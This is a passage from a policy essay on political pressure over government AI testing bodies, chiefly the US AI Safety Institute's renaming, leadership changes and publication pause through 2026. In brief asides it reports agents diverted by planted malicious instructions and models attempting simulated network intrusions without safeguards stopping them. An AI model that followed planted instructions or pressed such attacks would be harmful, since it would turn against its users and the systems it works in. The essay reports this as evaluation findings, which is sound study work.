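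No report from the institute had provoked the renaming, and no company is known to have asked for it. The most likely source of pressure was the US government. Earlier that week, at a summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance had attacked what he saw as excessive concern about AI safety, and Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the summit's declaration. Britain also wanted investment from AI companies, and it announced an agreement with Anthropic on the day of the renaming. Any of this could have influenced ministers, or they could simply have thought that security mattered more than bias.

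The institute's later funding and staffing suggest that the new name did not conceal a cut. By mid-2026 it had almost six times the funding of the NIST centre and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. If the funding comparison uses the American centre's full $15 million for the year, the British budget was just under $90 million. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director, and the institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister.

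The institute has continued to publish unwelcome findings. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said that the institute's testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested. Documents that OpenAI and Anthropic released with their 2026 models list several weaknesses that the institute discovered. But it has no legal power to demand access to a model, so companies that grant access voluntarily can withdraw it. This gives them some influence over the institute even without a politician's help.

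So far this is the clearest example of democratic control in the group. The minister announced the change himself, explained it and applied it to every developer. As far as outsiders know, he did not hide a finding or dismiss anyone for one. The loss is harder to judge, because research on biased AI could have embarrassed the same companies and nobody can say what studies the institute would have done if it had kept that subject.

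### The dismissal of the US labour statistics commissioner

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the monthly count of jobs. On 1 August 2025 it reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July and lowered its earlier figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. Revisions are routine because some employers respond late, but these were unusually large.

President Trump claimed, without offering evidence, that the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, had rigged the figures to make him look bad, and he ordered her dismissal the same day. The Senate had confirmed her by 86 votes to 8 in 2024. William Beach, who had held the job during Trump's first term, condemned the decision.

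McEntarfer's deputy ran the bureau after her dismissal. Its next report, on 5 September, showed no improvement. It put the August gain at just 22,000 jobs and revised June's small increase to a loss. To replace McEntarfer, Trump nominated E. J. Antoni, a conservative economist who had criticised the bureau. He withdrew the nomination at the end of September, but McEntarfer did not get her job back.

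Fear probably had little effect on the figures because one person cannot easily change them. Hundreds of employees collect and process the answers using published methods, and the commissioner normally sees the results only when they are finished. A guideline panel or a small testing team has much more room for judgement. The dismissal may do damage in other ways, such as by influencing the choice of future commissioners or making the public less likely to believe the next good news.

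No industry seems to have wanted this override. Banks and investors rely on the job figures and would rather have accurate ones. The override was therefore not capture in the sense used here, although Trump used the same method that Weeks had used for Ritchie's benefit. It also fits the democratic view badly because Trump, though he acted openly and gave a reason, punished an official for a finding. The bureau's conduct in September somewhat supports the view that agencies can resist, though well-established procedures seem to have protected its figures more than rival overseers did.

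### What famous cases hide

All these disputes became public, but most such disputes probably don't. Suppose overseers threaten 100 agencies, and 70 soften their findings while 30 publish theirs unchanged. The overseers punish three of the 30, and one punishment causes such an outcry that they reverse it. Historians will write about that case, and their readers may conclude that agencies usually win.

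Fame also favours some levers over others. Three of the six cases involve the removal of a single person, which makes a good news story. None of them turns mainly on a report that an overseer held back before publication, perhaps because outsiders so seldom learn of one. (The reported instruction to the NIST centre in 2026 is an exception.)

The same selection hides evidence against capture. Members of Congress contacted the National Bureau of Standards about AD-X2 for years without changing its finding, and other agencies have surely received similar letters that had no effect. Histories also leave out ministers who sensibly stopped useless studies. A fairer sample would cover all of an agency's work, whether or not it caused a dispute. For example, a researcher could follow all 19 of the health agency's guidelines, record which ones threatened somebody's income, and count how many of those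 led to a complaint in Congress.

| Case | Who objected | Overseer and lever | Result | View it best supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-X2, 1953 | The seller | Commerce secretary; leadership | Director and finding survived, mail ban did not | Resistance, mostly by scientists |
| Back-pain guideline, 1995 | Back surgeons | Congress; budget | Agency stopped writing guidelines | Capture by threat |
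| Gun research, 1996 | The NRA | Congress; budget and mandate | CDC largely withdrew until money returned in 2019 | Capture by threat, with some democratic justification |
| CMA, 2025 | Ministers | Ministers; leadership | Fewer merger cases, more consumer cases | Democratic control |
| AI Security Institute, 2025 | Nobody in public | Minister; mandate | Well funded and still publishing | Democratic control |
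| Labour statistics, 2025 | The president | President; leadership | Commissioner gone, weak figures still published | None fully; some resistance |

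## What happened to the US AI Safety Institute, 2023 to 2026

The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute in the same year as Britain. Of the four levers, only the budget has stayed roughly the same.

### A testing body without a statute

The Commerce Department created the institute within NIST in November 2023, at President Biden's direction. No act of Congress defined its work. The department wanted it to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models and for authenticating AI-generated content. It would also give researchers places to test for new risks and known harms, and coordinate with similar institutes in allied countries.

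Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, chose several of the institute's first leaders. NIST lists Paul Christiano among them, as head of AI safety. He had previously led work on model alignment at OpenAI. Transformer reported that he still held the post in July 2026, after the later leadership changes.

The institute signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*. It and its British counterpart then tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the two governments' first joint evaluation. The institute started with a $10 million budget and a consortium that grew to more than 280 organisations, including the major AI companies.

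### Fears of closure in early 2025

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, stepped down soon afterwards, and in February the administration left the institute's staff out of its delegation to the AI summit in Paris. A week after the summit, Axios reported that the government was about to cut 497 jobs at NIST, including those of 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half of the staff who worked on semiconductor subsidies. The Effective Altruism Forum post *US AI Safety Institute will be gutted, Axios reports* shows how people who followed the institute took the news.

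It is not clear how many people the institute itself lost. Senior officials often leave when a new administration takes office, so Kelly's departure is weak evidence of pressure. The institute kept testing models while its staff waited to hear what the new administration wanted from it.

### The mandate before and after June 2025

On 29 May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the administration had chosen a new name that kept the word "safety". An early draft of the press release gave the renamed institute largely the same responsibilities as before. Five days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

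Lutnick complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". This was a strange description, since the institute's standards were voluntary. A week earlier he had sounded more sympathetic to testing. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he told an awards ceremony that people wanted somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?", and added that "we're not going to regulate it".

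The table compares the plans that the Commerce Department announced in November 2023 with the tasks it announced in June 2025.

| Subject | Plans of November 2023 | Tasks from June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | Standards for safety, security and testing | Guidelines on security, and help for industry in writing voluntary standards | Kept, without "safety" |
| Testing | New risks and known harms | Unclassified tests for national security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable" ones such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons | Narrowed |
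| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | None | Dropped |
| Agreements with companies | Not listed, but signed from August 2024 | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Kept |
| Rival countries' AI | None | Tests of its abilities, security flaws and possible backdoors, and studies of how widely people use it | Added |
| Other US agencies | General cooperation with government | Joint methods and tests with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies | Made specific |
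| Other countries | Shared work with allied institutes | Opposition to "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and US "dominance" of international standards | Replaced |

People read the change in opposite ways. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", while SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* described a shift towards innovation and away from safety. MacKenzie is right about most of the daily work. The centre remained part of NIST and still writes guidelines, signs agreements and tests models for dangerous abilities. It kept working with Britain, even though its list of tasks no longer includes cooperation with allied institutes.

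The centre's main new task is to oppose foreign regulation. This is advocacy, while the other tasks on the list involve finding something out or helping others measure it. The advocacy could conflict with the centre's testing. If the centre published a finding of serious danger in an American model, a foreign regulator could cite it to justify the rules the centre is supposed to oppose.

In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan gave the centre more tasks. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)* counts 17. One was to work with American developers to protect the private sector from security risks in AI. Another was to study whether leading Chinese models followed the Chinese Communist Party's talking points and censorship, and to publish the results "as appropriate".

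### Published tests of Chinese models

The centre quickly began evaluating Chinese AI, and at the end of September 2025 it published an evaluation of several models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives about four times as often as the American models used for comparison. The centre also tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them.

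Two months later, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* rated a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, as the country's most capable yet, though still behind the leading American models. In April 2026 the centre evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

The centre handled American models differently. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) announced that the centre and its British counterpart had found security problems in the two companies' systems. It referred readers to blog posts by OpenAI and Anthropic for the details, so the public learned about the flaws from the companies themselves, mostly as a list of improvements. This arrangement was in place well before the centre was reportedly told to stop publishing.

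### The director who lasted four days

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to lead the centre. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall. Accounts differ on who made the decision and on whether Burns had started.

Officials asked Burns to resign as director after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post story described in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to give it unrestricted use of its technology. Transformer also reports White House involvement and says Burns was removed four days into his tenure.

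Mitchell (2026) gave a milder version in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, an article for the conservative Daily Signal. According to the article, the Commerce Department picked Burns, then selected Fall while Burns was still completing the hiring formalities. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had "decided to move in a different direction". The Daily Signal had first reported that Burns would leave the centre and later amended the story, presumably because, by the department's account, he had never formally started there.

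These versions can be reconciled. Someone four days into a government job is usually still completing paperwork, and the department could have announced a decision made by the White House. Only the Post gives a reason. Burns's LinkedIn profile showed that he had been at Anthropic since December 2024, so the people who chose him must have known. If the Post is right, they had not told the White House, or nobody there had paid attention.

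Fall was a more conventional choice. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit that does technical research for the government.

### Missing web pages and a pause in reports

By spring 2026 the centre also had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing them in May without explaining why. Outsiders could no longer look up what the companies had agreed to, but the agreements seem to have survived, since the centre went on testing unreleased models.

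In the first week of June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Under the order, companies could voluntarily give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before its wider release. An earlier draft had reportedly set this period at 90 days. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

A few days later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, had directed the centre to stop publishing reports on its reviews of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. The officials worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre would continue to test models and share its results inside the government.

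The Journal described this as a pause while the administration put the executive order into effect. The White House announced in August that the testing framework was ready, but in November ABC News still described the centre as having stopped publishing. Either officials did not regard the order as fully in effect, or the pause had lasted longer than its stated purpose required.

### Export controls decided around the centre

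The clearest test of the centre's influence came in the same week as the Journal's story. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a model of the same class as its restricted Mythos models, with extra safeguards for public use. Lutnick then imposed export controls on the company by letter, ordering it on national security grounds to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. Anthropic took both down. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order came on 12 June and the models returned on 1 July.

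Formally, the centre's own department made this decision, which concerned the kind of danger the centre exists to measure. But Transformer concludes that the centre was "only peripherally involved" and that its evaluations had little influence. The centre does seem to have tested the model a few days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do.

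The people with the most influence worked outside the institute. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. Transformer describes a struggle for influence among Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders, with Lutnick apparently less important than his signature suggests. Politico's list of officials in the first discussions, as given by Transformer, includes Cairncross, a Commerce under secretary and three White House aides, but not Fall. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, but Cairncross was also holding his own technical meetings.

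Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access. The department lifted the controls after about two weeks, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. Anthropic said at the time that the centre's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

So the centre may have had more to do with ending the controls than with imposing them. But the only public account of its finding comes from Anthropic, the company it had examined. Because the centre's own reports were on hold, nobody outside the government could check whether its researchers were as impressed as the company said, or whether they had added reservations that Anthropic left out.

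Most of this story depends on unnamed officials, and people who lose an argument in government often tell reporters that the winners ignored the experts. But Axios and Transformer agree on the main point, and Transformer reports that the centre had a similarly small role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer's explanation is that no law obliges officials or companies to listen to the centre, so it could have been left out without anyone intending to exclude it.

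### What the centre published after the pause

In July, a month after officials reportedly told it to stop, the centre published assessments of two AI models. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published on 17 July, rated the Chinese model about equal to an OpenAI model released seven months earlier. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed on 23 July, a week after Moonshot AI released the model.

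In one test in the Kimi K3 assessment, a model has to break into a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one attempt out of ten. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average. In another test, on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks.

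An attacker could learn something from these results, so fear of helping attackers can't have stopped all publication. The summary's text names Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 but refers to the American models that outperformed them only as "the most cyber-capable U.S. models".

Reports on other subjects continued to appear into the autumn. The table lists the main items that the centre or its partners released after the reported instruction.

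| Date in 2026 | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | A Chinese model |
| 23 July | Assessment of Kimi K3, with the British institute | A Chinese model |
| 28 October | DualChem, a test by the company Scale AI in partnership with the centre | How to measure risks in chemistry |
| 24 November | Draft guideline | How to measure the extra ability that AI gives its users |

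FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem as a tool for government agencies that need to judge a model's risks. NIST's November draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), was still the newest item on its list of AI news in early December.

The pause therefore seems to cover only assessments of models, and at first it did not cover all of them. The centre's assessments of Chinese models continued for at least six weeks after the instruction. They then seem to have stopped too, since NIST's list shows none after Kimi K3, though the list is incomplete (it omits GLM-5.2). Officials may have exempted Chinese models or cleared the two July reports individually. Outsiders can't tell which, because no rule has been published.

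Neither of the July summaries of the Chinese assessments includes results on censorship or propaganda, although the Action Plan had asked for them and the 2025 report on DeepSeek had included them. Security does not easily explain the omission, because knowing that a chatbot repeats party slogans does not help anyone carry out an attack.

### Fall's resignation and questions from Congress

Fall resigned on 20 July, three days after the GLM-5.2 assessment and about three months after his appointment. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. A Commerce official said in Axios' *Scoop* that the department had always meant Fall's appointment to be temporary. The department's April announcement had called him the "next Director" and mentioned no time limit. But Raman had reportedly been reviewing candidates for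 several weeks, so the department was at least partly prepared.

MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* counts Fall as the second director to resign in three months, while SAN counts him as the third testing chief to leave in about a year. The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks. In November, more than three months later, it still had not named one.

In a letter of 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, asked Lutnick for specific justifications for the changes of director, the missing web pages and the blocked reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also asked whether the centre would test future Chinese models for propaganda, and set a deadline of 1 September. The letter goes beyond the evidence in saying that the White House had "abruptly ousted" Fall. News reports described a resignation,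 and none gave a reason.

### A second new name and closer ties to the White House

In September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). By 30 September NIST had applied the new term to its nine-year-old main page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017). By 12 October news agencies were calling the centre by its present name, CAISSI.

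This renaming changed much less than the one in 2025. The centre's page lists the same tasks as before, including the duty to oppose foreign regulation. It now uses "SI" instead of "AI" and, in a few places, refers to "NIST staff" instead of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

The change in who directs the staff matters more. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move.

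A senior Commerce official said in the same story that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months before, which would have been around April. If so, Cairncross already shared responsibility for the centre when he and others told it in June to stop publishing. The instruction would then have come from one of the centre's own managers, with Lutnick's consent, rather than from an outsider who had bypassed him.

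On 8 November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The two reports probably describe the same arrangement, one as a plan and the other as it worked in practice. Because they rest on different sources, the general direction is fairly certain, though the details are not. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

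Formally, the centre is still part of NIST and Raman is still its acting director. An informal reporting line to the White House doesn't require an order, notice to Congress or a change to an organisation chart, so the public has no document that shows who approves a report.

### Ten million dollars or fifteen

Reports of the centre's funding differ mainly because they count different things. ABC News gives $10 million a year, the amount Congress provides. Transformer gives about $15 million for 2026 because it also counts $5 million of a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a government fund for improving agencies' technology. The centre is spending the $10 million loan over two years.

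The comparisons with Britain differ for the same reason. ABC News puts the centre's budget at about an eighth of the British institute's, which implies a British budget of around $80 million. Transformer's ratio implies a similar figure, just under $90 million, so the British budget is far larger by either count.

Nobody seems to have used the centre's budget to punish it. Congress still provides the $10 million the centre started with, and the loan has temporarily raised its spending by half. But its funding has not kept up with its work. Since 2023 it has taken on the tests of Chinese systems, the tasks in the Action Plan and a part in the administration's new testing framework. When the loan runs out, it will have to do all of this on its original budget unless Congress provides more.

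## Whose interests the changes to the institute served

Most of the largest AI companies had publicly asked Congress to make the institute permanent, and some were still asking for a stronger one in 2026. This is evidence against the obvious suspicion that the government weakened the institute to serve the companies whose products it tests.

### Five explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts |
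|---|---|
| Capture by industry through the White House | Companies or investors ask for a weaker centre, officials agree, and findings that would hurt American companies disappear |
| A new government's policy | Changes come early, officials announce them, and they match what the government does elsewhere |
| Secrecy for national security | Officials withhold dangerous details about every country's models and go on publishing harmless results |
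| A quarrel with Anthropic | Decisions hurt people and products connected with Anthropic and leave its competitors alone |
| Rivalry among White House offices | Testing continues, but control of it passes to whichever office is winning |

These interests overlap. An industry may have persuaded a new government to adopt its policy, and an official who wants control of testing can also sincerely believe in secrecy. Separating the interests is still useful because the changes to the centre's mandate, leadership and publications may have had different causes.

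### What AI companies asked for

In October ITI and ARI (2024), a technology trade association and a non-profit that campaigns on AI policy, asked the leaders of Congress to write the institute into law and fund it by the end of the year. The 66 signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir. They wanted the institute to test models before release and warned that other countries might otherwise write the rules. Many of them had made a similar request in July, without Anthropic and Google. Congress did not pass the law.

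By March 2025 the institute's future was in doubt, and trade groups had become more careful. In i2Coalition's *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025), eight organisations told Lutnick that downsizing NIST would harm the American AI industry. They did not name the institute, and they accepted a need to move towards "a security-focused approach". ARI sent a separate letter supporting the institute by name to Lutnick and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, according to Axios' *Science and tech agency cuts spark industry pushback* (2025).

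The trade groups got roughly what they had asked for that June, when the centre kept its tests and concentrated on security. But they may have asked for it because they expected it to happen. A lobbyist who wants to save most of a programme has good reason to give up the part that the new government dislikes.

Industry support continued after the renaming. Axios' *Industry urges Lutnick to keep AI risk framework* (2026) reports that trade groups for technology companies, banks, carmakers and cable firms asked Lutnick not to change NIST's voluntary guidelines on AI risk. Their members had spent time and money following the guidelines, and they feared that officials would cut the parts they considered "woke". In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter urging the House's budget committees to fully fund NIST's AI work. Congress had given NIST $55 million for that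 work, including $10 million for the centre.

OpenAI asked for the most. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, proposed giving the centre permanent legal status, more money, faster hiring and a director who reports to a cabinet member. Once the centre had enough experts, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them to its tests before release and publish the findings. OpenAI also wanted civilian scientists to do this work, whereas the White House had just put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of evaluating risks, as SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) points out.

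OpenAI's terms favoured developers. The centre could recommend changes to a model but not block its release, and a company could go ahead without penalty if the centre missed its deadline. If ten models needed tests in the same month and the centre had staff for six, companies could release the other four untested. Congress would also override state laws on the same risks, including those of California, New York and Illinois.

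OpenAI wanted a tester that would be useful to it. A respected centre that can't say no gives a company something to show its customers and an argument against stricter laws. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the labs also saw cooperation with the government as a way to avoid "more draconian steps".

None of this suggests that the leading developers wanted a weaker centre. However, a company could easily sign a public letter and say something different in private.

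### Investors and officials who opposed safety rules

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, did not sign the October 2024 letter. In *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025), its policy team urged the White House to regulate harmful uses of AI and leave the development of models alone. The team, which includes the firm's chief lobbyist, Collin McCune, argued that compliance costs hurt startups, some of which have no lawyer on staff, more than large companies. According to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026), top White House officials regularly call the firm before any other outsider when they consider a move affecting companies' AI plans.

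That is remarkable access, but the firm's public requests don't match what happened to the centre. In its summary of the 2025 recommendations, the firm asks for a new body that would give startups computing power, data and tools for evaluating models. It doesn't ask for the institute to be shrunk or closed. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* even suggests that a technical federal office could test what AI can do in areas such as chemical and biological attacks, and whether it can evade human control. The NIST centre already does much of this testing.

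The timing also makes investor influence a weaker explanation for the events of 2026. Sacks and his colleague Sriram Krishnan, both Silicon Valley figures, had played key roles in shaping the administration's AI policy, according to Axios. Sacks gave up his post that March, and Krishnan was due to leave at the end of June. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council carried on their work, which included a push to override state AI laws.

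Meanwhile the administration was moving towards more testing. In May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the move a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach. Tech Brew's *Trump's AI reversal* said plans to vet models might annoy technology leaders who had backed Trump's second term.

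Companies may have had more success influencing the executive order. CyberScoop reported that Trump postponed the draft with the 90-day testing period hours before he was due to sign it, and the final version had a shorter period. Developers benefit from a shorter wait, and some may have lobbied for it. But the government could shorten the wait without weakening the centre or preventing it from publishing.

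### Election spending as a possible threat

Legislators are worth looking at too, because in Chamon and Kaplan's theory a group can influence them by threatening to fund their opponents. The AI industry now has the means to do this through the super PACs it has set up, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they act independently of the candidates.

The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that a16z founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors.

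A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit, on condition that the money not go to elections.

Such committees follow the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. As Sledge describes the approach, a committee builds up a huge reserve, uses some of it to punish candidates who favour unwelcome regulation, and gives money to allies in both parties. This is close to the threat in Chamon and Kaplan's model, except that voters and legislators can see it.

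The biggest attempt at punishment targeted Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Bores ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. By Sledge's slightly lower count, the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, or 42% of their primary spending.

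Another legislator could conclude from this that supporting AI regulation may bring an opponent $8 million but may also bring the legislator $15 million in support, and that defeating one supporter of regulation may just elect another.

Leading the Future took fewer risks in the general election, spending about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for a South Carolina Senate seat, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Across the election cycle, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Stan reports that most of the Republicans they backed in close races lost, and that Leading the Future had just over $20 million left. That would pay for two more campaigns as large as the one against Bores.

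A super PAC can lose most of its races and still worry a legislator who doesn't want to face $8 million of hostile advertising. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, which may be true of the elections.

No known document or witness links this money to a decision about the centre. Lutnick changed its mandate two months before Leading the Future existed, so the network's spending can't explain that change. The later changes also came from the executive branch, whose officials don't run for Congress. At most, fear among legislators might help explain why Congress has not given the centre a legal basis.

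Some legislators have defended the centre openly. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios on 30 June 2026 to ask that it resume publishing, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Democrat Ro Khanna wrote to Lutnick six weeks later. Letters are much easier than legislation, but neither man seems to have thought the subject too dangerous to raise.

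### The new mandate of June 2025

The change of government best explains the new mandate. Lutnick announced the mandate within five months of the inauguration, and it matched the administration's dislike of AI rules. Carvao (2025) read the new name as a turn from long-term risks and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was still months away and the centre continued to publish, so neither the dispute nor secrecy explains it.

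The industry still benefited from the changes. The centre became companies' main contact in the government and took on a duty to oppose foreign regulation, which helps almost every American developer. That duty is the best evidence in the mandate for industry capture. But the trade groups that wrote to Lutnick in March had asked for "international harmonization", which is very different from American "dominance" of international standards.

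The centre also kept its power to test American models, which a captured government would have had good reason to take away. MacKenzie quotes Brad Carson, ARI's president, partly crediting industry groups for the survival of the centre's core mission. If he was right, industry pressure protected the centre from a government that might otherwise have cut more.

### The directors who left in 2026

The quarrel with Anthropic best explains the removal of Collin Burns in April, since his past work for the company is the only reason news reports gave. Some officials intensely disliked Anthropic. After the June dispute over its models, one said that people who had argued for giving the company a chance now felt that "They screwed us", according to Axios' *They screwed us*. Another source said that Anthropic and the administration seemed to "speak in different languages".

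The government could also have given a less personal reason for removing Burns. He had just left a company whose models he would have had to test, and a government could reasonably want a director without that conflict of interest. But the Commerce Department knew about his career when it chose him. Anthropic's competitors may have preferred someone else, but none is known to have asked for his removal.

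The quarrel is a much weaker explanation for Chris Fall's resignation, since he came from a research non-profit, not Anthropic. Rivalry among officials is a better guess. The June executive order assigned the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* also notes that the White House didn't name the centre among the agencies developing Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities.

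The officials above Fall also disagreed with each other. Axios reports that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Treasury Secretary Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough. Reuters relayed a later White House complaint about coordination with the Commerce Department, which also points to rivalry.

In October Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, became the leader of the new Super Intelligence Force, which also included Bessent and Vice President Vance (Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Fall's reasons are unknown. The head of a small testing unit could easily tire of working under so many people, but the department had said that his appointment was temporary.

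### The halt to reports on AI models

The official reason for the halt is secrecy, which fits the executive order issued a few days earlier. Under that order, the NSA's director decides when to share the results of classified tests with developers and researchers. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* describes the halt as a repeat of this approach and objects that secret decisions are hard to contest.

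But the July assessments show that the rule covered Chinese models less strictly than American ones, which it should not have done if danger were the only reason. Officials may have judged that warning the public about Chinese models was worth the risk, as Budd argued in his letter. A rule applied this way is a policy on competition with China as well as on security.

Rivalry probably contributed to the changes. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes the order as a win for Bessent and Cairncross. Cairncross had helped to order the halt. A civilian centre that publishes its own results might contradict a classified process or make it look unnecessary. Budd proposed that the NSA and the centre work together, so at least one supporter of the administration's security aims saw no need to choose between them.

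Industry capture explains the centre's pattern of publication quite well, but it explains the halt less well. The centre published weaknesses in Chinese models and kept quiet about those in American ones, which American developers would presumably like. Developers had little to gain from the halt, because the centre was already leaving them to describe the flaws it found in their models. A week earlier, OpenAI had asked for a system in which such findings would be public. The halt may even have hurt Anthropic, because an official report confirming that its safeguards were strong would have been more convincing than its own account.

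The quarrel with Anthropic adds little here. Officials worried about the company's Mythos model, but their instruction seems to have covered every American developer.

### An industry that disagrees with itself

The basic models of capture by threat assume a single group with a single goal, but the AI industry has competing interests. Developers who want a respected tester compete with each other, and investors in startups worry about costs that large developers can easily afford. Even one company can appear on both sides. OpenAI has asked for mandatory tests, while its president, Brockman, helps to fund a network that wants light regulation.

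Opposing groups can partly cancel each other's threats. In the earlier condition, an agency publishes if v, the value of publishing, is greater than q × L, the expected punishment for doing so. Now suppose another group wants the finding published and may get an overseer to punish silence. Let r be the chance of that punishment and M the loss it would cause. Publishing is then worth v − q × L to the agency, and silence costs it r × M, so it publishes if

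v > q × L − r × M

If publishing carries a one-in-ten chance of a loss of 40, and silence carries a one-in-ten chance of a loss of 30, the threshold falls from 4 to 1. Only one of the ten agencies in the earlier example then stays silent, down from four. This protection works only if the second group knows that the agency has something to publish, and a competitor may not know that.

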